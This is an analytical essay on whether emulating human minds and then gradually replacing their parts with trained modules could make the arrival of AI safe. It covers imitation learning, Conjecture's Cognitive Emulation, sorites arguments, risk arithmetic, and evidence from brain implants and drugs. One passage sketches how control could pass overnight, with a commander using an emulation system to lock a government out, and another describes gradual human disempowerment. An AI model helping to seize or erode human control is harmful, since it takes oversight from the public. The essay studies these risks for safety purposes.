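He also insists on training the network from scratch, because a large pretrained model already knows far more than any one person. A new network would probably not start out much smarter than the person it imitates, even if the other precautions failed. Once the emulation worked, he would let it write its own software tools, meaning programs that work for reasons the emulation understands. He distinguishes these from large machine-learning systems, so his plan would allow some of the engineer's external tools but not necessarily the trained ones.

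### Human reasoning without a copied brain

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed to emulate human thinking without imitating any particular person. Its *Cognitive Emulation*, published in February 2023, describes systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company called this logical emulation, as opposed to the physical emulation of neurons. A step in the reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it gave the results a human mind would logically give and did nothing hidden in the background.

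Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a system in which developers would write out the steps people take to solve a task and build a component for each, using language models sparingly. The user could read the steps, correct them and intervene. The company ruled out training a single network to handle a whole task, because nobody would understand the resulting goals. It called any computation that works for unknown reasons "Magic", and wanted to use little of it and always know where it was.

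Conjecture saw this as an advantage over brain emulation. A finished emulation is a black box, so people who trust it are trusting the process that made it. Conjecture wanted a product that people could trust by inspecting it.

It predicted that human motives would not carry over, and presented this as desirable. It treated emotions, values and desires as largely separable from the ability to reason, leaving a system that a careful user could direct to many tasks. Safety would come from keeping the system's abilities within a roughly human range, where people have long experience of what can go wrong and existing laws more or less work. The remaining danger would be misuse by the people in charge. This is almost the opposite of Wyeth's view that a person's values are as complex as her whole mind. The approach also requires skills and motives to be separable, which nobody has established.

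A chess player who commented on the proposal doubted its central example. He calculates a few moves ahead, but most of his skill is an opaque sense of which moves look good, trained by thousands of puzzles and games. He can sometimes justify a move afterwards but cannot write the skill down. When he learned how the chess program AlphaZero combines a trained network with search, its way of playing seemed like his own. Conjecture itself had listed much of human intuition as Magic, so a system might not be able to reason as a person does while containing very little Magic.

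### Whether it matters where the parts came from

These proposals share the idea that if a system reasons and chooses as a human would, it does not matter whether its parts came from a brain, a training run or a programmer. Conjecture comes close to saying this outright, and adds the test that its systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement that relies on them without changing the result much. Turchin's proposal for empty blocks and Gwern's for interchangeable regions apply the same idea to parts of a mind. Wyeth considers a program that has learned a person completely to be as much an emulation of that person as one made from a scan.

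If this is right, a world could move from copied minds to fully trained ones and keep what made the copies safe, as long as each system still chose as a human would. Replacing copied parts with trained ones would not by itself be dangerous. A system built almost entirely from brain tissue data could still be unsafe, for instance if its few trained parts had replaced its conscience.

The proposals differ in the level at which a system must match a human. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires an emulation to match the original's internal dynamics (F = f). Turchin requires a match only where the blocks exchange signals, while Gwern also requires a match with recordings from inside each region. Wyeth scores the network only on the person's actions and hopes that easy prediction will lead it to her internal dynamics. Conjecture wants a match at each step of an argument that a person could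 write down. At any of these levels, two systems can agree in every case checked and still differ in an unchecked one.

### Situations with nothing to imitate

A network learning to imitate the civil engineer could train on thousands of hours of her work at her desk, but it would have no examples of her running a government or living for a thousand years at high speed. Nobody knows what she would do in those situations. Accurate imitation over an afternoon is therefore much easier than human-like behaviour in new situations, where the safety of a powerful system would matter most. This is the same objection as in the gap-filling argument, but applied to whole minds rather than to trained parts of an emulation.

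Experiments from May 2026 suggest that safe behaviour may be particularly hard to extend in this way. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that learned by imitating a safe teacher with agents that imitated a teacher who did the same tasks but ignored safety. The tasks were controlling a simple mathematical system under a risk of disturbances, flying a simulated quadcopter around dangerous areas, and using a language model for customer-relations work. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. These agents used no brain data, and their safety consisted of avoiding or handling marked risks, which is much simpler than having good motives. Still, Wyeth expects developers to get several attempts as long as an imitator's abilities do not generalise much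 further than its alignment, and the result casts some doubt on that condition.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary, including one from Gwern and one from Yudkowsky about a rational subroutine inside the learner. Wyeth cites their work but suspects that imitation with very large networks is unsafe by default. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, an imitator that doesn't cause extinction could still drift far from the person it was supposed to represent.

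Learning is the hardest thing to imitate. Critics of Wyeth's plan pointed out that a person keeps learning for years, whereas a network that only imitates her stops at what its training covered. Developers could add a separate system for continual learning, but that system might change the network's aims, and the case for trusting pure imitation would not cover those changes. Wyeth replied that he wants to train the network by imitation alone, with better algorithms, so that it also picks up how the person learns. He argued that AI in general is much less dangerous if it never learns to handle unfamiliar situations, and that if it does learn to, imitators should gain the ability at about the same time. This last claim is doubtful, because an AI that learns by trial and error can discover from its results whether it handled a new situation well, while an imitator needs to know what the person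 would have done, which may not be recorded anywhere.

Turchin would rely on testing. He argues that a faulty emulation would not kill everyone as soon as it started, so its makers could correct problems as they appeared, and the scaffold would catch others. This is reasonable for faults that appear early, but the scaffold's detectors would need to recognise forms of madness that no human patient has had, so they face the same difficulty with new situations as the mind they monitor.

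Gwern's scheme is a more direct remedy because the builders can keep replacing trained regions with measured ones, leaving less to imitation. He also argues that separately trained networks are often nearly the same once their parts are matched up, which would make a good model more likely to have found the brain's own solution. But the remedy would fall short if the builders still had to guess the learning rules of the measured regions.

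Conjecture's best answer was to avoid the problem by keeping systems out of situations where human experience gives no guidance. A system's components would do small, known jobs, and a person would stay involved. This could work for writing reports or checking bridge designs. It is less convincing for Conjecture's intended purpose of speeding up research on aligning superintelligence, where nobody has much experience. One commenter noted that many fast copies of a human-level system could do things that no human has done.

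### The proposals in 2025 and 2026

Of the four, only Conjecture's had a company behind it. Conjecture's *2 Years*, from February 2024, announced that the firm was "all in" on cognitive emulation. By then the company was building hybrids of language models and ordinary software, meant to perform primitive mental steps with perfect accuracy and combine them into larger tasks. That December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) recast the plan as "cognitive software", and the company sought partners for *Tactics*, a programming product it called the foundation of cognitive emulation. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder and chief executive, announced that the project was coming to an end. He moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI.

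A commenter warned in 2023 that a competitor to mainstream AI needed to have started years earlier. The growth of language models since then supports that warning, though the end of a company does not show that its idea was technically wrong.

Wyeth is still working on his plan. He has restated the case for imitation more briefly and is trying to develop a theory of how a network can learn to learn as a person does, but he reported little progress on the theory in the discussion of his 2025 post. Gwern's modular brain still appears to be only a design. Like that design, Stanford's planned human brain model relies on whole-brain measurements.

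A commenter on Wyeth's post described an open-source sideloading project that gives a language model a very long prompt about a person, and reported surprisingly good results given how few resources it used. The commenter had also published a personal "mindfile" for anyone to experiment with. Wyeth replied that even retraining a large existing model on a person's data was unlikely to produce an emulation that generalised properly, and that prompting a model would be worse.

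## Whether gradual change removes the second transition

The civil engineer's operators could take her from a faithful emulation to a fully trained system through thousands of small changes, none of which anyone would call the arrival of de novo AI. It is a fallacy to conclude that there is no second transition to worry about just because no single change crosses a line. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning for more than two thousand years as part of the sorites paradox.

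### The heap

The fallacy is known as the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for "heap". Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains aren't a heap, nor are three, and repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a million grains aren't a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If removing a single grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then the last remaining grain is still a heap.

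The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) lists what a sorites puzzle needs: an ordered series of cases, each only slightly different from the next, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. The puzzle exists only because the two ends differ, as a heap of a million grains differs from a single grain. In the same way, the lack of a sharp line between the emulated engineer and the fully trained system is no evidence that the two are alike.

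Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can discover. Others hold that there is a cut-off but that no particular number is it, because people have never defined "heap" that precisely. Degree theorists think "this is a heap" becomes gradually truer as the grains pile up. On any of these views, a regulator could be sure that the engineer was no longer an emulation without being able to say which change made that so.

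Degree theories would allow a system to be 70% an emulation, which seems to suit hybrids, but they are hard to apply to words that depend on several qualities at once. Two reddish patches may differ in both hue and brightness without either being redder than the other. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether an emulation with a pruned region is closer to the original than one with retuned synapses.

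Danger also need not change at the point where a word starts or stops applying. If lorries park on a weak bridge one at a time, people may disagree about when the bridge becomes "overloaded", but one particular lorry will bring it down. Similarly, the engineer could stop being an emulation through changes too small to notice, while the danger from her rose evenly or appeared all at once at some point in the series.

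### Step risk and state risk

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks is relevant here. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

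The emulation-first argument treats the arrival of de novo AI as a step. Suppose that step carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the world divides it into twenty changes, each with an independent risk q. The total is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>20</sup>,

which comes to 20% when q is about 1.1%. An inspector who examined each change separately would see a risk of about one in ninety every time. The world would still face the same danger as from a single large step, so the AI term in the formula for two transitions would not change.

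The 1.1% is an illustration, chosen to make the totals match, and the total risk depends on how the failures are related. If one hidden cause decided the outcome of all twenty changes, the total would be only 1.1%. If at most one of the changes could ever fail, it would be about 22%. A shared cause is plausible when the same team uses the same training method each time, and a shared cause favours small steps. But the risk may not be spread evenly. Nineteen harmless changes could come before one that carried the whole 20%, for instance because it removed the engineer's ability to refuse an order.

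Going slowly also adds state risk, because the world spends longer with partly altered minds, rival operators and unfinished safeguards. If this condition has a constant hazard h per year and lasts T years, and the steps together carry a risk r, the total becomes

1 − (1 − r) × e<sup>−hT</sup>.

If r is 20% and the hazard is 1% a year, twenty years of gradual change carries a total risk of about 34.5%. It would be safer than one immediate step only if r fell to just over 2% during those twenty years.

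In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes the same kind of trade-off for AI, comparing humanity to a heart patient who can wait, at a small daily risk, or have a dangerous operation. He concedes that there may be no specific moment when anyone launches superintelligence, but expects the problem to have the same structure in a continuous process. He also cites a simple timing model by Binder (2021), in which the best time to act is when the proportional rate at which safety improves equals the background hazard rate. For the engineer, a pause between changes is therefore worthwhile as long as each extra month reduces the risk of the next change by more than the risk of waiting that month. Bostrom often favours keeping pauses short, largely because people die of ordinary causes while they wait, but this reason has less force for emulations, which do not age.

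### Fifty small losses

Gradual change can also take a system far from where it began without any accident. Suppose the operators test each version of the engineer on a large set of decisions and count how often she chooses as the original would. If each change preserves 99% of the remaining agreement, agreement after n changes is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is about 90% after ten changes and 61% after fifty.

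The 61% figure is also illustrative. It assumes that each change disturbs a random 1% of the decisions on which she still agrees with the original, and never restores any. Agreement would be 99% if all fifty changes disturbed the same 1% of decisions, and 50% if each disturbed a different 1%. Changes made for a single purpose, such as faster bridge design, probably overlap a good deal, so 61% may be too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, because an altered learning rule would keep adding disagreements after the operators stopped making changes. The percentage also gives every decision equal weight, although whether she accepts being shut down matters more than a hundred decisions about which bolt to use.

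Evidence from living brains suggests that small losses don't simply multiply when the brain has time to adapt between them. *Neuroplasticity*, a review of research on patients with gliomas (a type of brain tumour), reports that people with slow-growing lesions tend to have fewer deficits than people with sudden ones such as strokes. According to *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours*, the brain is also much better at bringing distant areas into use when a tumour grows slowly. This only loosely supports spacing changes out, because tumours and strokes differ in more than speed, and an emulation could adapt in this way only if its builders had reproduced the brain's capacity to reorganise.

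Adaptation could cause its own problem by changing regions that no one had edited. *Presurgical Executive Functioning in Low-Grade Glioma Patients Cannot Be Topographically Mapped* suggests that slow-growing tumours cause areas all over the brain to reorganise, which slightly disturbs the brain's overall functioning. The engineer's untouched regions might reorganise around each trained part in the same way. By stage 4, the regions that her operators still listed as copied could differ from the originals, and the operators could not tell this from a list of replaced parts.

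### Replacing a part and improving it

Losses cannot compound if each replacement loses nothing. To examine this case, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced every month by a circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, Dave's brain is entirely artificial. He has behaved throughout as he would have without the replacements, and he may not have noticed them.

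Chalmers argues that Dave stays conscious. He finds it very hard to believe that replacing a single tiny component would make Dave's consciousness vanish. He also finds it implausible that it would fade, because Dave would then at some stage be badly wrong about his own experience while talking and acting normally. Chalmers thinks Dave probably also survives as the same person, because if Dave is the same person after each month as before it, he is the same person after 100 months.

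Chalmers recognises that a critic could call this a sorites argument and reply that survival comes in degrees. He is not convinced, because if so, the brain's ordinary replacement of its own matter might be slowly killing everyone. Whatever the truth about survival, the argument is sound for behaviour. If each version behaves exactly like the one before, the last behaves exactly like the first, however many there are. If each version is only nearly the same as the one before, the differences can accumulate, so 99% agreement at each step can become 61% overall.

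The engineer's operators would mostly make improvements, such as the trained hippocampus and the adjustment that stops her getting bored. These changes are valuable because they make her behave differently, so Chalmers's argument is no reason to expect the hundredth version to behave like the first. Even a module sold as a plain replacement would probably be an approximation, and the argument applies only to exact duplicates.

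Chalmers briefly discusses enhancement. If his mind were overhauled one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity between stages, he thinks it would be reasonable to hold that he had survived. But the emulation-first argument requires more than survival. A person can live through a religious conversion, or thirty years in a corrupt ministry, and come out wanting different things. An engineer enhanced this way might count as the same person at every stage and still become someone nobody should trust to design an AI.

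### Four kinds of change

A system's composition, meaning which of its parts are copied and which are trained or designed, matters to the second transition mainly through its effects on what the system can do, what it tries to bring about, and who holds control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It adds that control comes in levels, that one group can have it while another has lost it, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

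Each of the four could change smoothly while another changed abruptly:

| | A gradual change | A sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Operators replace 1% of the engineer's emulated tissue each month | They switch to a fully trained system over a weekend |
| Capability | Each new module makes her slightly faster | One missing module finally lets the others work together |
| Motives | Her priorities shift as a trained module selects her memories | A new executive module misreads her goals |
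| Control | Supervisors approve more and more of her designs unread | Somebody locks the supervisors out |

A gradual change can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. Three years of small changes might feel slow to an emulated engineer running faster than human speed, but not to her human supervisors.

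### When control passes overnight

Suppose copies of the engineer run a country's power and water supply, and their operators replace 1% of the emulated tissue with trained modules each month. For the first five years, the operators need other people. Technicians maintain the computers, officials sign the orders, and the copies might refuse to do something monstrous. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that even dictators today rely on others in this way.

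Each new module reduces that dependence a little. In month 61, a new module takes over the last maintenance job that needed a human technician. The trained share of the system rises from 60% to 61%, and its abilities hardly change. But whoever commands the system can now ignore everyone else, and that night the commander locks the government out. People could date this transition to the hour, but an inspector who looked only at the system's composition would have seen little difference between months 60 and 61. The commander might also be a human with an obedient system, in which case the public has lost control to a person and the system's motives need not have changed.

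People's reactions could produce a sudden break even earlier. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation that a technological threshold is near. A solvent bank can fail because its customers expect it to and all try to withdraw their money at once. Likewise, technicians who heard in month 40 that the system would soon be able to do without them might shut it down while they still could. A rival country might attack for the same reason. Either could happen without any change in the machinery since the month before.

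### When nothing is sudden

Human control could also disappear without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without human work. If machines replace most of that work, this reason no longer holds. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Companies that profit from the change can use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes further change easier. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, and that rapid economic growth might hide the loss.

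In the engineer's world, cities might each year give a little more of their work to copies of her that had been altered a little more. A city council would keep its legal right to reject a bridge, but eventually nobody on its staff could follow the designs. Years later, most new bridges might carry equipment between data centres. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the council would still control small matters such as the opening date, but would have lost control over what the city builds and for whom. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, describes a similar gradual loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

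Whether this history contains a second transition depends on what the phrase means. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which would exclude this history. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), replies that this overlooks smaller harms that build up until they pass critical thresholds. Gradual change can remove the second transition if the term means an event with a date. But if it means that minds with human motives used to direct the world and something else now does, the transition has happened in full. Gradual replacement would remove the danger only if the resulting capability, motives and control were also acceptable, and a smooth replacement is no reason to expect that they would be.

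Jedlička doubts that society would change so quietly. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as people noticing, organising and fighting back. The criticism is fair, but resistance might make the change violent without making it safe. Resistance would also be harder in a world of emulations, because operators could edit many of the minds with the most reason to object.

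### What small steps gain and lose

The main advantage of small steps is that operators can react to what they learn. Bostrom concludes that when a system's safety is uncertain and testing is possible, developers should follow a policy of moving quickly after good results and waiting after bad ones, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Changing the engineer in fifty small steps gives operators fifty chances to apply this policy, instead of the one they would have if they replaced her all at once. Unlike a surgeon, they can also save a copy of her before each change and restore it if something goes wrong.

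The value of these chances depends on how much the operators learn from each one. In Bostrom's model, a system with a given probability of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test with the same probability, so the operators usually cannot tell from the tests whether the risk is 10% or 20%. A run of successes is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose the operators think there is a 50% chance that their changes are harmless and a 50% chance that each one carries a 2.2% risk of disaster. After ten changes without a disaster, the probability that the changes are dangerous has fallen only to about 44%.

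Compensation can also hide a problem. *Comparative Analysis of Brain Coping Mechanisms in Small Left-Hemisphere Lesions* compares tumours that doctors found by chance with tumours that had caused symptoms, and suggests that those found by chance probably went longer without causing symptoms because the brain had compensated successfully. An emulation might likewise keep doing excellent work while using up its capacity to adapt, then fail after a change no larger than earlier ones.

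Restoring a saved copy of the engineer would not undo changes in the world around her, where thousands of firms might by then have organised their work around the altered version's abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this kind of dependence to that on power grids, which a society cannot switch off without immense losses. A change is easiest to reverse just after it is made, when the operators have had the least time to discover what it did.

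Gradual change also provides no obvious occasion for a decision. A company that planned to replace the engineer outright would have to get the plan approved, but an adjustment to one module might never reach a board meeting. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington illustrates this trap with an unpleasant task that could always just as well wait until tomorrow and a dieter for whom one more chocolate makes no difference. The operators could escape it by committing to a full review after every tenth change, though the number ten would be arbitrary, as many legal thresholds are.

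Even a scheduled review can go wrong if the reviewers' standards shift as the system changes. One proposed solution to the sorites paradox relies on the difference between judging neighbouring items as a pair and judging one item by itself. An inspector who compares this month's engineer with last month's may correctly find them alike every time, but would be shocked by the latest version if she had last seen the original.

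People can widen a category when examples of it become rare. In an experiment described in *When experience does not promote expertise*, Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots ranging from mostly blue to mostly purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Inspectors who hardly ever saw an unaltered emulation might similarly start to pass altered ones as faithful. However, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 study of people looking for cancerous cells, notes that rarity more often makes observers report fewer cases, and that feedback on their accuracy can influence which way they err. Inspectors of hybrids would seldom get such feedback, because someone would first have to know how faithful each system was.

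The operators could reduce the problem by always comparing the engineer with her stage 0 self. If each change alters 1% of her decisions, a test of twenty decisions against the previous version has only an 18% chance of revealing any difference. After fifty changes, with 39% of her decisions altered, the same test against the original would almost certainly reveal one. Some differences would not be due to the changes, because even an unaltered engineer would not decide identically every day. If this variation were 5%, for example, it would hide a single change, but the accumulated drift would still be easy to see. To avoid running the original again, the operators could save her answers to a fixed set of questions, as long as nobody used those questions to train the modules.

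## Whether human motives survive replaced and pruned parts

Her operators could compare the altered engineer with her stage 0 self and find that she had changed, but only after altering her. They would want to know in advance which parts they could replace without changing what she wants. Nobody has replaced part of an emulated person, so the nearest evidence comes from patients who have received brain implants, been treated with drugs or lost brain tissue, and from artificial networks that developers have retrained, pruned or joined together.

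### A model in place of part of the hippocampus

The engineer's trained hippocampus has a modest forerunner. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. They used these electrodes to fit a mathematical model to part of each patient's hippocampus. The model predicts the firing of neurons in an area called CA1 from the firing of neurons in CA3, a neighbouring area that sends signals to CA1.

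In the memory task, each patient saw an image, waited briefly and then picked it out from several others. The researchers built the model from recordings of trials the patient got right, then used its predictions to stimulate CA1 while the patient looked at new images. Short-term memory improved by 37% over baseline, and recognition of pictures seen up to 75 minutes earlier improved by 35%. Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that eight patients took part and that, in Hampson's view, the system boosts a patient's own memory but does not replace it.

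These patients still had their own working circuit, whereas the engineer's operators would remove hers. A rat experiment came closer to replacement. According to the article *Memory Prosthesis*, Berger, Song and colleagues chemically disabled the connection from CA3 to CA1 and bridged the gap with a chip running the model. The rats had to remember one lever and, after a delay, press the other. They succeeded over 90% of the time with the chip and under 50% without it.

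The same group also tried something close to splicing in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013). They ran trained and untrained rats through the lever task at the same time in separate chambers. The untrained rats knew how to press the levers but had never had to remember one for more than about three seconds. When a trained rat's hippocampus produced a pattern that predicted success, the researchers sent the model's version of it to the same area of the untrained rat's brain, which improved that rat's performance over delays of 8 to 16 seconds. The rat only had to remember left or right, so the pattern carried very little information, and both animals were doing the same thing at the same moment.

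Later human trials gave less clear results. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reports on 25 patients and concludes that stimulation helped people with a history of brain injury more than others. The combined averages offer little support for this, since memory improved by about 15% in patients with no such history, 16% in those with repeated milder injuries and 14% in those with serious ones. The researchers also left out the results for pictures of buildings, because one of their two models had always worsened memory for them.

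In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues gave 14 patients fixed patterns of stimulation, each meant to strengthen memory for one category of image, such as animals or tools. Memory improved significantly in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category and worsened in five. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of 67 would look significant by chance. Each combination had so few trials that the study had only about a 10% chance of detecting a typical effect. Patterns meant for one category also changed memory for others, improving it in seven combinations and worsening it in nine, so they were less specific than the researchers had intended. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes memory prostheses as still largely exploratory.

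None of these trials tested whether a patient's aims had changed, and a few seconds of stimulation at a time would probably not change them. The rat experiment is good evidence that a fitted model can stand in for one connection during one simple task. The 2024 trial points to the risk of a module affecting some memories more than others. If the engineer's module stored her successes more reliably than her mistakes, she would become overconfident, even though everything she remembered had really happened.

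### Sharing a decision with a machine

A trained part can also come between a person's intention and her action. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues worked with three people without motor impairments and one who was paralysed. A cap of electrodes recorded each person's brain activity from outside the skull, and software turned it into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second program, the copilot, inferred what the person was trying to do and helped do it.

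With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate. The participant also used the arm to move blocks to assigned places, which had been impossible without the copilot. These results measure what the person and the copilot achieved together, not how much of each action the person decided.

A copilot can influence which target is chosen as well as the path to it, because when it has to guess the target from a weak brain signal, it also relies on what people usually want. Suppose it starts out treating one target as nine times as likely as another, and the person's brain signal then favours the unlikely target by four to one. The combined odds are still nine to four in favour of the target the person didn't want. A better copilot would make this mistake less often on average, but could still make it whenever somebody wanted something unusual.

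The experimenters assigned the goals in this study, so participants had little opportunity to choose one that the copilot would rate as unlikely. A better test of whether the person or the copilot determined the outcome would let people choose such goals and count how often they achieved them. The result would be directly relevant to the engineer's tools and modules. If a planning module completes her half-formed ideas, her actions could drift towards what engineers usually do even if her motives stayed the same.

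### Stimulation that makes people hasty

Deep brain stimulation acts more directly on decision-making. Surgeons place electrodes in a small structure deep in the brain, and a device under the skin sends continuous electrical pulses through them. Doctors use the treatment mainly for Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. A common target is the subthalamic nucleus, which helps hold back an action while a person considers it.

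*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that compare patients with the stimulation on and off. Stimulation repeatedly made it harder for patients to slow down when a choice called for care. In two of three studies of a task with conflicting cues, it significantly increased errors among the fastest responses but not among slower ones.

The review explains this with a standard model in which the brain accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. If v is the strength of the evidence, s the amount of noise and a the threshold, the probability of choosing the better of two options is

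1 / (1 + e<sup>−2va/s²</sup>).

Suppose the engineer's settings make va/s² equal to 1.5, so that she chooses wrongly about 5% of the time. If a replacement part lowers her threshold by a third, she decides in a little over half the time but chooses wrongly about 12% of the time. Her preferences and evidence are unchanged. Operators who judged her by speed might count this as an improvement, even though she would be more dangerous to clients who needed her to be cautious.

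A change in a small part of the brain can have such wide effects because of how the surrounding circuits connect. According to Herz and colleagues, the number of neurons falls roughly a thousandfold between the input and output ends of the basal ganglia, the group of deep structures that includes the subthalamic nucleus. Signals from much of the cortex therefore pass through relatively few neurons. A trained replacement for those neurons could affect almost everything the engineer did, though it would replace only a tiny share of her brain's neurons.

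### Drugs that change what people want

Clinical studies consistently find fewer problems such as compulsive gambling after surgery on the subthalamic nucleus, although patients' haste might be expected to cause more. Herz and colleagues attribute this to reduced medication. Patients who receive stimulation usually need less of the dopamine-boosting drugs that treat their disease, and those drugs affect what people want as well as how well they move.

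*Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) reports that some patients develop disorders such as gambling, compulsive shopping and binge eating. Estimates of how many are affected range from 15% to 40%. These disorders are strongly associated with drugs that imitate dopamine. A few patients become recklessly generous instead. Many patients do not regard their new behaviour as a problem, and their families often describe it very differently.

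A simple learning model shows how this could happen without any damage to the wiring. Suppose the engineer repeatedly makes a bet that wins one pound with probability p and otherwise loses one pound. After a win, she moves her estimate of the bet's value towards +1 by a fraction α of the remaining distance. After a loss, she moves it towards −1 by a fraction β. Over time, the estimate settles around

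V = (αp − β(1 − p)) / (αp + β(1 − p)).

If p is 45% and she learns equally from wins and losses, V is −0.10, and she avoids the bet. If she learns 50% more from wins than from losses, V becomes +0.10, and she wants to keep betting, so changing one number in the learning rule has given her a new desire. The model leaves out most of what happens in a real patient, but Herz and colleagues list learning from outcomes among the processes that dopamine alters.

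Reducing the drugs does not remove every risk. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* describes a study of 217 patients who received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Twenty-two of the 23 who had an impulse control disorder beforehand had recovered completely a year later, but eight patients developed a new one.

These drugs provide the best human evidence that a small chemical change can alter character while leaving memory and intelligence largely intact. This evidence applies to emulations better than most evidence from brains does, because a builder who set one chemical constant slightly wrong might produce a similar effect wherever that constant applied. But Parkinson's disease also makes people vulnerable to such changes, so 40% would be a poor estimate of the risk for a healthy brain with a wrong constant.

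### Whether patients become different people

Researchers disagree about whether stimulation changes personality more broadly. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked Parkinson's patients before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners rated these characteristics before surgery and again six and twelve months after it. Among the 49 pairs who finished the study, four patients reported a meaningful fall in at least one characteristic and 23 reported a meaningful rise. The care partners' ratings were similar.

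Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found a much less reassuring pattern. They asked 17 patients with stimulation, and a close relative of each, how the patient had changed since treatment began, typically about four years earlier. Twelve patients said they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four in the study's abstract) thought the patient had become less so.

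The first study is larger and does not depend on memories of what patients were like years ago, but it had no comparison group. The second also covered 15 patients who received medication through a pump instead of stimulation. Eleven of those patients' relatives reported more anxiety or emotional instability too, so that change may not be specific to stimulation. Neither study assigned treatments at random, so neither can fully separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease or changes in medication. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, had already identified the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of this research.

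Relatives may notice changes that patients miss. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2015 study of 40 patients, relatives reported that patients planned ahead less after three months of stimulation. Likewise, an altered engineer might sincerely say she felt like herself, because she would be using her altered mind to judge the change.

A change can also restore a person. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers before treatment and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before their illness. Six patients are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts make "the same as last month" a doubtful standard for any mind that was already unwell, including an emulation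 that came out of scanning with a fault.

### Large losses and small ones

People can lose a great deal of brain tissue and keep most of their abilities. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied four adults who had lost most of one hemisphere to epilepsy surgery between the ages of three months and 20 years. Their general intelligence was largely intact, and none had consistently impaired social or emotional processing, but all four described some difficulty in everyday life, such as having few friends or misreading non-verbal signals. Good recovery is also possible at an older age. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected most of one hemisphere because of a stroke.

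These cases are compatible with the evidence that slight chemical changes alter character, because losing a hemisphere and taking a drug affect the brain differently. Most brain structures come in pairs, one on each side, so removing a hemisphere usually leaves one of each pair, and the remaining half has years to adapt. A drug reaches both sides at once and can alter how they adapt. Replacing the engineer's hippocampus on both sides would differ from losing a hemisphere more than the small size of the hippocampus suggests, because none of the original would remain.

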